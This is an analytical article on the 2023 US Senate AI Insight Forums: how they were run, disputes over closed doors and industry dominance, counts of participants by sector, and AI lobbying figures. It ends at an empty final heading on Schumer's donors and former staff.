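# Industry dominance and the balance of participants in the Schumer AI Insight Forums

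## How the forums were run and who could speak

The AI Insight Forums were nine closed meetings on artificial intelligence that four United States senators hosted for their colleagues between 13 September and 6 December 2023. Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat and then the Senate majority leader, ran them with Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. The four called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. Company executives, academics, union leaders and advocates spoke, while senators and their staff came to listen. Schumer wanted the meetings to prepare the way for comprehensive federal legislation on AI.

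Critics inside and outside the Senate feared that technology companies would dominate the forums and persuade legislators to adopt rules that suited them, an outcome known as regulatory capture. The counterweight was supposed to come largely from civil society, meaning organisations outside government and business, such as civil rights groups and consumer advocates. Some counts of the forums also include unions and think tanks in this category. Invited groups would have little influence if they had no chance to speak, so the rules of the meetings matter as well as the guest list.

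### From the SAFE framework to nine meetings

Schumer announced the forums on 21 June 2023 in a speech at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The prepared text, in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, proposes a process and a framework, SAFE Innovation, with innovation as the "north star". SAFE stands for security, accountability, foundations (chiefly democratic ones, such as elections) and explainability, which is a user's ability to learn why an AI system gave the answer it did.

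Schumer offered no bill and mostly asked questions about how far the government should intervene through taxes and spending, how to balance private AI systems against open ones, and how to keep competition open to more than a few big companies. But he had already decided against forcing companies to reveal the intellectual property in their algorithms, which he said would do harm and stifle innovation. He took this industry-friendly position before the forums, though after months of talks with more than 100 developers, executives, researchers and advocates.

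Schumer argued that the usual method would not work on its own because AI was changing too fast and Congress had too little experience with it. Senate bills normally take shape in committees of senators that each cover one field, such as commerce or the judiciary. AI cuts across many of those fields, and the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group gave this as a reason for its existence in its May 2024 policy roadmap. The group began with three briefings for senators in the summer of 2023, the last of them classified. Nine forums followed, held on six days.

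| Forum | Date (2023) | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 September | Inaugural forum: AI in general |
| 2 | 24 October | Supporting US innovation in AI |
| 3 | 1 November | AI and the workforce |
| 4 | 1 November | High-impact uses of AI, such as finance, health care and housing |
| 5 | 8 November | Elections and democracy |
| 6 | 8 November | Privacy and liability |
| 7 | 29 November | Transparency, explainability, intellectual property and copyright |
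| 8 | 6 December | Safeguarding against AI risks, including "doomsday scenarios" |
| 9 | 6 December | National security |

### The rules of the room

The forums dropped most of the procedures of a committee hearing. At a hearing, witnesses read opening statements, sometimes under oath, and each senator then gets five minutes to question them, normally in public.

The hosts chose the participants and also invited every other senator and the relevant Senate staff. They kept the press and the public out, and for the first forum they promised only a readout afterwards, as VentureBeat reported. The organisers encouraged all senators to attend, but their notice, which Axios (2023) obtained the week before, warned that the format gave senators no opportunity "to provide remarks or to ask questions to the speakers". At an IBM event in New York in July, Schumer had said he wanted experts to talk to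 one another "while senators and our staffs and others just listen", VentureBeat reported.

The hosts asked the questions. Seddiq's *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event* described the plan for the first forum as two three-hour sessions of guided questions and answers. Schumer would moderate in the morning and Rounds in the afternoon, when some of the chief executives would hand over to deputies. On the day, participants had three minutes each to speak on a topic of their choosing, and then Schumer and Rounds led a group discussion, according to Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) in *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others about whether to*. Twenty-two such statements take 66 minutes, so most of the day went to discussion led by the two senators.

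The arrangement also shifted power within the Senate. In a hearing, a senator who distrusts a witness has five minutes to ask about whatever the witness would rather avoid. At the first forum, only the moderators could ask such questions. Senator Mike Rounds's office (2023) told constituents afterwards that the technology leaders had answered "all of our most pressing questions", but that can be true only of the questions the moderators thought to ask.

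### The quarrel over closed doors

Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat and member of Schumer's leadership team, objected to the forum being held in private. If technology billionaires wanted to lobby for rules that protected their near-monopolies, she said in the Washington Examiner's *Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate* (2023), they could do it in public. She said the Senate already had a forum for questioning them, and "It's called a hearing." She attended anyway, and complained to Axios (2023) about senators sitting there without asking questions.

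Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who, like Warren, wanted to break up the largest technology companies, stayed away from what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech". He spoke to reporters outside the room and told Communications Daily (2023) that legislation should not be "dictated by tech moguls". The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which assesses national AI policies, had made a similar complaint in June about the earlier private briefings. It wrote to Schumer that Congress should work in the open and that senators should put any AI risks they had identified on the public record.

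The hosts answered the criticism in several ways. At a Washington Post event on the eve of the first forum, Rounds said some participants might be "a little bit more candid" behind closed doors, MeriTalk reported. He also wanted a format that would hold the attention of as many senators as possible. Schumer said expert advice was needed in such a highly technical field and, according to Fortune (2023), compared the process to the one behind the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American semiconductor manufacturing. Young called the criticism "unhelpful" and asked Warren and Hawley to name the people they thought were missing.

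Even Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who has attacked corporate power throughout his career, saw nothing wrong with "bringing folks together and having an exchange of ideas". Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who was then investigating Meta and Google over alleged suppression of conservative content, also supported the forums. He called Warren's objection odd because senators could hear from everybody and still make up their own minds.

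Rounds's point about candour is plausible, but outsiders have almost no way to check it. Any franker talk benefited the people in the room, while the public got fairly polished statements from the companies. For instance, Mark Zuckerberg's prepared remarks reached the public, and Google's Sundar Pichai expressed general approval of a government role but declined to go into specifics.

Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, could make a stronger defence of the format because he had been holding the hearings that Warren asked for. Executives of Microsoft and OpenAI had testified before his Judiciary subcommittee, most recently on the day before the first forum. He had also met Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, in private beforehand, and saw no reason for senators to limit such contact. He and Hawley had drawn on what he learned from witnesses to write a framework that would require AI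 developers to register with an independent oversight board. The Washington Examiner estimated that the Senate would have held around a dozen hearings on AI by the end of that week.

So the forums did not replace public questioning, but they left a much thinner record. Tech Policy Press, an online publication, posted a full transcript of Blumenthal's hearing on 12 September. Its running account of the forums, *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023), had to cover the 13 September forum using official statements, remarks to reporters and leaks.

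Schumer also defended the forums by saying that the committees would still have the final say. In June he had called them the "key drivers" of AI policy, and at the end of his opening speech at the first forum he promised to rely on them once senators had listened and learned (Senate Democrats, *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate's Inaugural AI Insight Forum*). Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Commerce Committee, said the forum was already speeding up her panel's work.

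After the last forums, Rounds said the group had "five or six" bills in mind and that he wanted to pass on its ideas without claiming ownership of them. Later, he said in Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023), "we can grin and say we had a part in that". Any bill would still have to get through committees that the AI Working Group did not control, so it is hard to argue that industry was writing law in secret. But the hosts plainly hoped that private discussions would influence what the committees took up, and Warren and Hawley were worried about that early influence.

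### What changed after the first forum

Straight after the first forum, Schumer told reporters that later ones could be open to the public, but they stayed private. The organisers' notice had already described "this and future" forums as a dialogue between experts, and the roadmap describes senators as moderators across the whole series. It is less clear whether ordinary senators regained the right to ask questions. In Miller's accounts of the later forums, Schumer is the only senator who asks the participants a question.

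Publication improved when Senator Chuck Schumer's office put participants' statements online in *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*. It did the same in December with *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*. These are written submissions, although the office introduced them as statements made at the forum. They show what participants such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Andreessen Horowitz wanted senators to know, but not who answered whom or which arguments the hosts followed up.

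The meetings also became shorter and narrower, and fewer senators attended. More than 60 attended at least part of the first forum. On 8 November, eleven senators besides the hosts dropped in on one or both of the day's sessions. On 6 December, two came to the eighth forum and five to the ninth. This weakens one of Rounds's arguments, since the format was meant to hold the interest of many senators but did so only on the first day, when Elon Musk and Bill Gates were present. Participants in the later forums were mostly addressing the four hosts and congressional staff, a smaller audience that still included the people who would write the roadmap.

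### Who got the time

Miller set out to collect whatever became public about the series, but the tracker contains no transcripts of the forums and no measurements of speaking time. The schedule allows a rough estimate of how long each person could have spoken if participants had shared the time equally and the hosts had said nothing. Each of the 22 people at the first forum would have had about 16 minutes over the day. The second forum lasted three hours and had 21 participants, who would have had between eight and nine minutes each. The fourth and eighth forums lasted two hours, with 16 and 17 participants, so each person would have had about seven minutes. How far the actual division departed from equal shares is known only from recollection.

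Two weeks before the first forum, Deborah Raji, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies algorithmic bias, posted a complaint that many of the chief executives would be "talking heads" for their policy and communications teams while academia and civil society were underrepresented. The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation* reproduced her post. At the forum she stressed that AI was already doing harm. Afterwards she told Jalonick and O'Brien that the organisers had taken "a lot of care" to make the conversation as balanced as it could be, but she was still unsure which voices the senators would listen to. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican in the audience, had expected a "nothingburger" but said afterwards that she had learned a lot.

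Participants in the second forum told Tech Policy Press that it had been thoughtful and civil. Schumer opened it by recalling that everyone at the first forum had raised a hand when he asked whether government had a role in regulating AI. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University and a former White House adviser, thought this moved the discussion from whether to regulate to what to regulate and how. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who leads the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, saw open tension over regulation but nothing that felt "completely insurmountable", and thought Congress was really paying attention. She also noticed that industry's emphasis on federal research money seemed to appeal to Schumer. Her observation carries some weight because she represents civil society and was otherwise pleased with the meeting, but it does not establish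 whether industry persuaded Schumer or merely agreed with him.

The sharpest complaints about speaking time concern the fourth forum. Several people in the room told Miller that Hoan Ton-That, chief executive of the facial recognition company Clearview AI, got a notable amount of airtime. Ton-That described how Ukraine had used the software to identify Russian soldiers and how it had helped to track down child predators. A labour leader answered that facial recognition had also been used to surveil workers and unmask protesters. Miller attributes Ton-That's prominence to facial recognition being a large topic that afternoon and to the loose format, which let people speak more freely than at a hearing. Miller's sources are anonymous and "notable" is imprecise, but nobody in the account disputes the claim.

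Dominique Harrison, a racial equity consultant at the same table, had the opposite experience. Representatives of financial companies had talked at length about what AI could do for banking. Harrison, who had already spoken, wanted to say more about lending algorithms that treat communities of colour unfairly and about the lack of safeguards, but in the two-hour session "there just wasn't enough time for me to raise my hand again". Julia Stoyanovich, who directs the Center for Responsible AI at New York University, was happier with the day. She had found the first forum unbalanced and was glad that later ones brought in more diverse voices.

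By December the hosts were shaping much of the discussion through their choice of questions. Schumer opened the eighth forum by asking each participant to state, in thirty seconds or less, a "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability that advanced AI ends in catastrophe, and a matching "p(hope)". Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had called for a pause in training the most powerful systems, rejected the question because he thought people would decide the outcome, so it made no sense to forecast it like the weather. He noticed that the participants who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI. Regulatory capture also came up, as a suspicion that companies such as OpenAI talked up the dangers to get rules that would keep competitors out, but attendees said the group quickly dismissed it.

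At the ninth forum, on national security, Schumer's opening remarks ran to about 450 words and referred to China, its government or its investors eight times. He put the first few questions to Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google and then chair of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy organisation. He asked about the need to develop AI for defence and intelligence to keep the United States' advantage. Schmidt, like most of the industry representatives present, called for more government funding. Participants said little about whether such spending was wise or what its dangers were.

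Matthew Biggs, president of the International Federation of Professional and Technical Engineers and the only union leader in the room, challenged technology executives who urged the government to make "big bets" on AI. He reminded them that they were talking about "billions and billions of taxpayer dollars" and asked for strict oversight of how agencies spent the money. Miller reports that Biggs was able to speak at length under this format. But Schumer had framed the session around competition with China before Biggs's turn, and the opening questions had invited the answer Biggs was arguing against.

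## Who was invited, forum by forum

Critics of the AI Insight Forums said that industry outnumbered everyone else. The guest lists are public, so counting can largely settle this part of the dispute. Companies made up half of the guests at the first forum and were the largest group across all nine, but they were well short of a majority overall. Their share depends on how one counts trade associations, former executives and deputies.

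### The first forum: 22 people or 31

Twenty-two principals took part in the first forum. Ten led companies at the time: Elon Musk (Tesla and X), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Sam Altman (OpenAI), Sundar Pichai (Google), Satya Nadella (Microsoft), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Arvind Krishna (IBM), Alex Karp (Palantir, a data and defence contractor), Clément Delangue (Hugging Face, an AI company), and Jack Clark (a co-founder of Anthropic). Counting Bill Gates, Microsoft's former chief executive, eleven were current or former company leaders.

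The other eleven were more mixed. Eric Schmidt, who had run Google, attended as chair of the Special Competitive Studies Project. Charles Rivkin headed the film studios' trade association, and Eric Fanning headed the aerospace manufacturers'. Three union presidents attended, along with the leaders of two civil rights organisations, Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and Janet Murguía of UnidosUS. The last three were Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence and the Berkeley researcher Deborah Raji.

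The official list, in an appendix to the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's roadmap, has 31 names for that day. All nine extra people came from organisations that already had a principal there, such as Nick Clegg of Meta and Laura MacCleery of UnidosUS. They were probably stand-ins, since Axios' *Tech CEOs descend on Washington for AI forum* (2023) reported that Schumer had asked guests who would miss the afternoon session to send a high-ranking deputy.

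| Who counts as industry at the first forum | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Current company leaders | 10 of 22 | 45% |
| Also Gates | 11 of 22 | 50% |
| Also Schmidt | 12 of 22 | 55% |
| Also the two trade association heads | 14 of 22 | 64% |
| Company people among all 31 names, including Gates | 16 of 31 | 52% |
| The same, with Schmidt and three trade association officials | 20 of 31 | 65% |

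So whether industry had a majority among the principals can depend solely on how Schmidt is classified. The Daily Beast counted 13 "tech CEOs" among the 22 and called them the "vast majority", though they made up only 59%. It did not name the 13, and the figure is hard to reproduce. It placed Clark among the researchers and advocates, although Anthropic is an AI developer. Without him, and with Gates and Schmidt included, there are only eleven present or former heads of technology companies. Reaching 13 requires adding people such as Chowdhury, Rivkin or Fanning, who held the title of chief executive but did not run technology companies. Still, industry had at least 45% of the places under every rule in the table, and no other group came close.

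### All nine forums

The table below is a new count of the names in the appendix, because the appendix does not sort them by sector and Gabby Miller's running totals for Tech Policy Press stop before the last two forums. For the first forum, the table includes only the 22 principals. A place is one person's attendance at one forum, so someone who came twice counts as two places.

Each person is categorized by the affiliation printed in the appendix. "Companies" covers businesses, investment firms, law firms and commercial consultancies, including people listed by a former company post. "Others" includes academics, think tanks, advocacy groups, nonprofit AI laboratories and current or former officials. Gates is therefore counted under "Companies" and Schmidt under "Others".

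| Forum | Places | Companies | Trade associations | Unions | Others | Company share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Inaugural | 22 | 11 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 50% |
| 2. Innovation | 21 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 12 | 38% |
| 3. Workforce | 15 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 27% |
| 4. High-impact uses | 16 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 50% |
| 5. Elections | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 28% |
| 6. Privacy and liability | 16 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 19% |
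| 7. Transparency and copyright | 19 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 42% |
| 8. AI risks | 17 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 41% |
| 9. National security | 21 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 43% |
| Total | 165 | 63 | 8 | 16 | 78 | 38% |

Including trade associations raises industry's total to 71 places, or 43%, and gives it more than half the places at the first, fourth and seventh forums. At the third, union representatives outnumbered company representatives five to four. Counting the first forum's deputies barely changes companies' own share, which becomes 68 of 174 places, or 39%.

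Far more senators attended the first forum, where companies had half the places, than the sixth, where companies had fewer than a fifth. The average senator who attended therefore saw a panel with a larger share of company participants than the overall 38%.

Some organisations also sent different people to different forums. Microsoft had a representative at four forums, more than any other organisation. Google and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, each had representatives at three.

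### How other counts compare

After six forums, Miller reported that 44 of 108 attendees came from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from academia. The civil society figure includes unions and think tanks, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress to the conservative Heritage Foundation. Miller did not publish the rule for classifying attendees. The table has 39 company places through the sixth forum. Adding four trade association places and Schmidt gives 44, but other combinations would too.

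In May 2024, a coalition of advocacy groups answered the roadmap with a shadow report, Friends of the Earth's *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (2024). It gives the share of participants affiliated with the "tech industry" across the nine forums as 41% and links to Miller's tracker. The coalition probably applied a six-forum figure to the whole series, since 44 of 108 is also 41%. The same reconstructed rule gives 73 of 165 places for all nine forums, or 44%, so the 41% figure slightly understates industry's presence. However, the phrase "tech industry" overstates the tech sector's share, since the industry participants also included Mastercard, Capital One and the film studios' trade association.

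The gap was wider for the second forum. *20+ Groups Tell Congress*, a press release from Turkopticon, an organisation of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform, cited an Axios count of 12 industry executives, five academics, three members of civil society and one labour leader. Only eight of the 21 fit the company rule, so the other four counted as executives must be borderline cases. These may include Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, or Austin Carson of SeedAI, a nonprofit that Miller describes as a company.

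Miller put the number of union participants after seven forums at 13 of 127. The appendix lists 14 by that point and 16 by the end, just under 10% of all places. Five of the 16 spoke at the workforce forum and none at the elections forum. At the other forums, unions usually had one seat.

Miller also described Schmidt as one of only two speakers to attend more than one forum. The appendix shows five: Schmidt, Karp, Fanning, Ylli Bajraktari of the Special Competitive Studies Project and Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO Technology Institute. Bajraktari apparently attended his first forum as Schmidt's deputy. Ballantyne is the only one of the five from outside defence and national security.

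### When affiliation misleads

Counting everyone from a company as a spokesperson for industry was sometimes wrong. Axios' *Inside Schumer's workforce, high impact AI forums* (2023) listed Margaret Mitchell and Cathy O'Neil among the "company speakers" at the fourth forum. Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, told Miller she hoped for rules protecting individuals and not just corporations, because "Corporations are good at protecting themselves." O'Neil ran ORCAA, a consultancy that audits algorithms for harm. Miller counted seven industry attendees and two consultants at that forum, while the table lists eight company people, including O'Neil. Moving both women to other categories would lower the company share from 50% to 38%.

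Industry was also divided. At the seventh forum, Sony Music and Stability AI both count as companies, but Sony Music owns recordings and Stability AI trains AI models, so their interests in copyright are opposed. Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild union, said he shared the concern of the publishers' and broadcasters' trade associations about AI companies that had scraped news sites to train their models. Unions and trade associations disagreed on other questions. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA wanted a federal right to one's own voice and likeness, while the Motion Picture Association wanted a narrower measure with stronger protection for free speech.

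The opposite error, counting people close to industry as independent, matters most for the ninth forum. Miller called it perhaps the least balanced of the series, although companies held only 43% of the places. The company column leaves out Schmidt and Michèle Flournoy, whom the appendix lists under the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Miller lists her first as managing partner of WestExec Advisors, a consultancy. If both count as industry, along with Fanning, the share rises to 12 of 21, or 57%. Several of the rest were retired officers or former officials. The American Civil Liberties Union, the Brennan Center for Justice and one union were the main counterweight.

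The choice of companies could also bias a discussion. Stuart Russell was "a little surprised" that the senators had invited people with a vested interest in denying extreme risk to a forum on extreme risk. Companies had seven of the 17 places that day, but two of those went to people from OpenAI and Anthropic, which took such risks seriously enough to employ people to work on them, so even at this forum the company participants did not all share the same view.

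### Who was missing

Before the first forum, more than 70 artists who used generative AI wrote to Schumer asking to be included in the discussion. Creative Commons, the nonprofit that organised the letter, noted that the hosts had invited the Motion Picture Association and the Writers Guild but no artist who worked with the technology, according to Axios. After the second forum, the actor and director Justine Bateman pointed out that only one of the 43 witnesses so far, the Writers Guild's president Meredith Stiehm, was an artist. The seventh forum partly met her objection by including the musician and producer Rick Beato and officials of two entertainment unions, though most of the creative side's seats still went to organisations.

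The digital rights group Fight for the Future wanted more Black, brown, disabled and queer human rights organisations at the first forum. Later forums included several Black civil rights and advocacy groups, such as the NAACP, the National Urban League and Color of Change. No organisation devoted mainly to disabled or LGBTQ people appears in the appendix.

The coalition behind the shadow report said two more groups were missing: critics of police technology at the fourth forum, and critics of the technology used to police migrants at the ninth. Miller's account gives the first complaint some support, since the reply it records to Clearview AI's chief executive on facial recognition came from a labour leader. Specialists in algorithmic harm attended the fourth forum, but no civil liberties organisation did. The second complaint is narrower than it may sound, because the ACLU and the Brennan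 Center both attended the ninth forum and raised security agencies' exemptions from AI safeguards, though neither was there to represent migrants.

### The dispute over the guest list

Raji suspected that academics and civil society were underrepresented at the first forum because many people in government wrongly assumed these groups knew less about the technology. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, likewise told the Daily Beast it was a "myth" that only the people who build AI understand it well enough to inform regulation. "We don't let the fox design the henhouse," said Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who would be a guest at the second forum six weeks later. He argued that the first forum set the tone and signalled "whose voices Congress is taking more seriously".

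Access Now (2023), another digital rights organisation, was dissatisfied with the second forum. It counted just three civil society groups there (the NAACP, the AFL-CIO Technology Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology) and asked for more room for human rights organisations. A week earlier, it had joined more than 85 groups in urging lawmakers to work closely with civil society. Its count omits nonprofits such as the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, but this does not weaken its complaint much because the complaint was about human rights work.

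The angriest objection was to the invitation of Clearview AI, which had built its facial recognition system from images of people who had not consented and had faced bans and lawsuits in several countries. Evan Greer, the director of Fight for the Future, said in the Washington Examiner's *Schumer insight forums address workforce and high-risk industries* that it was "like inviting an arsonist to a meeting about fire safety". Schumer did not answer the newspaper's questions about the invitation. Fight for the Future (2023) also wrote that Schumer had initially excluded civil rights groups from his AI discussions. That is wrong as a description of the forums, since Wiley and Murguía both attended the first one.

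Schumer insisted throughout that the lists were balanced. In *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Senate's First AI Insight Forum* he promised participants from business, civil rights, defence, research, labour and the arts. He later called the first panel "a balanced and diverse group", and in his opening speech, published by Senate Democrats, he said it included sceptics from labour, civil rights and the industry itself. Each of these groups was represented, but very few participants were researchers from outside the companies, and Raji was the only participant listed with a university.

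This suggests that Schumer judged balance by the range of perspectives, while his critics counted participants. The roadmap's account of the selection supports that reading. The hosts aimed to include developers, deployers and users of AI, suppliers of hardware and software, and "academia and civil society", a single category for researchers, think tanks, unions and civil rights leaders. A list that gave these three groups equal space would have been mostly industry. Schumer's claim of balance fits the numbers much better at the sixth forum, where only three of the 16 people came from companies. *Senator Schumer Opening Statement Sixth AI Insight Forum* (2023) calls a balanced group "a top priority".

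The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, praised the first list. Its vice president for technology policy, Bagchi (2023), wrote to Schumer that including civil society and small businesses was "a step in the right direction", and gave Hugging Face as an example of a small business. The letter shows that industry was content with the list, but that does not refute the criticism that industry had too many places on it.

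Julia Stoyanovich, who had no such stake, offers more credible support for the hosts. Her view that the forums improved after an unbalanced start fits the count. The company share fell from 50% at the first forum to 36% across the other eight, although it was also 50% at the fourth, which she attended. She also hoped that independent voices would be well represented when senators wrote legislation.

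### The public hearings had a similar tilt

If the closed process had caused industry's prominence, industry should have been less prominent in ordinary public hearings. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six "Oversight of AI" hearings that the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held in 2023 and 2024. Richard Blumenthal led the hearings, and his committee work was the obvious alternative to Schumer's format. Across the six hearings, 21 witnesses gave 15 hours of testimony.

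Leach describes the subcommittee's witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but her appendix classes eight of the 21 as technology industry only, three as partly industry and two as formerly industry. Her text also counts ten of sixteen participants as industry, which does not match the appendix. The rule used for the forums adds Mitchell, the former OpenAI employee William Saunders, and the head of the magazine publisher Condé Nast to Leach's eight, so that companies supplied eleven of the 21 witnesses, or 52%. Including two media trade associations raises industry's share to 62%. Both shares are higher than those for the forums, though one subcommittee's hearings are a small sample.

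Leach also coded passages by theme to see how senators used the testimony. She found three recurring ideas that industry witnesses put forward and senators took up: AI promises enormous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies must lead it to protect national values. Senators sometimes dropped the witnesses' caveats. Altman said that AI might one day help cure cancer but that current systems could not. At the next hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

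The example suggests that the senators got these ideas from the witnesses, but Leach's method cannot establish this, since the same claims were circulating widely outside the hearing room. Some of the optimism also came from outside companies. Russell, testifying as an academic, valued success in building human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more.

Seven of the 21 hearing witnesses, including Altman, Russell, Mitchell and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also appear on the forums' official lists. The clearest difference is that none of the 21 witnesses represented a union or a civil rights group, while the forums had 16 union places and most of the meetings included at least one civil rights organisation.

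## Lobbying and political money around the forums

The forums were only one form of access to senators. In 2023 senators also met registered lobbyists, raised campaign money, dealt with former aides who now worked with technology companies, and took advice from fellows paid by outside donors. *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, a May 2024 report by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, found that corporations and their trade groups hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI that year. Companies and trade associations had a much smaller share of the forum places, 43%.

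### How many lobbyists worked on AI

Lobbyists gain access largely by making themselves useful. AI lobbyists were spending much of their time explaining the technology to members of Congress and their staff with slides and briefing papers, according to ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*. Craig Albright, the top lobbyist at the Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, said "we are pushing on an open door". Varun Krovi, who lobbied for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, said these briefings build trust because the lobbyist is not asking for a vote. The forums were also meant to educate senators, but an executive there might face a union leader who could object, a check that private briefings lack.

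Lobbyists report their clients, and the issues and bills they worked on, to both chambers of Congress every quarter. Researchers count AI lobbying by searching these reports for keywords, so the totals depend on the words they choose. OpenSecrets, a nonpartisan group that tracks money in politics, searches for "AI" and "artificial intelligence", according to *AI Lobby Expands*. Public Citizen also included topics such as autonomous vehicles and facial recognition. Its later report, *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), added data centres.

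*Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?* (Henshall, 2024) reported that 158 organisations lobbied on AI policy in 2022 and 451 in 2023. Later in 2024, ABC News reported a slightly higher OpenSecrets count of 460.

| Measure | Source | 2022 | 2023 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations | Henshall; ABC News | 158 | 460 | 191% |
| Organisations, wider keywords | Public Citizen | 272 | 566 | 108% |
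| Lobbyist–client pairs | Public Citizen | 1,552 | 3,410 | 120% |
| Individual lobbyists | Tanglis and O'Grady | 1,332 | 2,210 | 66% |

Public Citizen's headline figure of more than 3,400 lobbyists counts each person once per client. There were 2,136 individual lobbyists. The 85% business share is also a share of lobbyist–client pairs.

The number of organisations lobbying on AI was rising before the forums began. OpenSecrets' *Federal lobbying on artificial intelligence grows as legislative efforts stall* counted 129 in the first quarter of 2023, 235 in the second and 323 in the third, and the first forum took place in the last weeks of the third. Public Citizen attributes the growth to the rapid development of AI and to President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order probably helps explain why the number of AI lobbyists approaching the White House rose from 323 in the first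 quarter to 931 in the fourth. But the Senate was the most common target, and 97% of the lobbyist–client pairs approached it at some point in the year.

The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, hired the most AI lobbyists (81), followed by the software company Intuit (64) and Microsoft (60). Only five of the 50 biggest clients did not represent business: two hospitals, the AFL-CIO, the older people's organisation AARP and the National Fair Housing Alliance. But technology companies hired only 20% of the lobbyists. The rest worked for clients such as banks, insurers, carmakers and broadcasters.

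Public Citizen's breakdown by sector lists 425 lobbyists under "advocacy", but this probably overstates public-interest lobbying because the category seems to include business groups. If 85% of the 3,410 lobbyists represented business, only about 510 did not. Unions, education, research and government account for 275, which leaves at most about 240 for public-interest advocacy if those four categories contain no business clients. Unions had 79 lobbyists, or 2% of the total, compared with nearly 10% of the forum places.

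### Why total spending is not AI spending

Organisations that lobbied on AI in 2023 spent $957 million on federal lobbying, according to an OpenSecrets figure that Public Citizen cites. This figure covers their lobbying on all issues, because lobbying reports give total spending for each quarter without dividing it by issue. A bank that mentioned AI once would add its whole lobbying budget to the total.

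Friends of the Earth's shadow report also gives no source for its claim that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent $64,154,433 on federal lobbying in 2023. The lobbying study it cites in the preceding sentence dates from 2021. The figure is still plausible. OpenSecrets found that the five largest technology companies, these four and Apple, spent $55.5 million in the first nine months of 2023. At that rate they would have spent $74 million over the full year, including about $10 million by Apple if the shadow report's figure is right. Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025) put the tech industry's 2023 spending at $68 million, though it may have used a different set of companies.

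Most of this money probably had little to do with AI. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) reports that the same five companies spent nearly $69 million in 2022. If they kept up their rate from the first nine months of 2023, their spending rose by only about 7% that year, while the number of organisations lobbying on AI almost tripled. Companies seem to have added AI to the work of lobbyists they were already paying.

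Spending by companies that make little besides AI is a better guide to AI lobbying, and it was small. Anthropic spent $210,000 in the first nine months of 2023, partly to support more funding for the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. OpenAI spent $380,000 over the year, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025). The American Civil Liberties Union, which lobbied on six AI bills, spent $760,000 in nine months, but that total includes lobbying for its other causes.

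The reports also do not show which side a lobbyist took, so the number of organisations that lobbied on a bill does not measure support for it. The ACLU, Microsoft and the Chamber of Commerce lobbied on the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would require impact assessments of algorithms that help decide who gets housing, credit or education. Technology companies lobbied on a bill to label AI-generated media, as did two unions, the American Federation of Teachers and the stage employees' union.

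Some spending never appears in lobbying reports. The defence company TurbineOne gets advice on its AI messaging from the lobbying firm Forbes Tate Partners, which is not registered to lobby for it and does not have to disclose the fees, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

### Whether speaking at a forum counts as lobbying

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, which requires these reports, does not make clear whether a forum appearance was lobbying. In general, anyone who speaks to a senator about legislation on behalf of a client or employer makes a "lobbying contact". The Act exempts testimony before a committee, subcommittee or task force of Congress, so witnesses at Blumenthal's hearings were not lobbying. The AI Working Group was not a committee, and it is unclear whether an informal group of four senators qualifies as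 a task force. If it does not, an executive who used a forum to argue for a particular law may well have made a lobbying contact.

The answer would seldom have mattered in practice. To count as a lobbyist under the Act, a person must make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least 20% of their working time for that client on lobbying over three months. A chief executive who came to Washington for a day would not qualify. OpenAI, for example, reported no lobbying for the first nine months of 2023, even though Sam Altman spoke at the first forum during that time.

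### Schumer's donors and former staff

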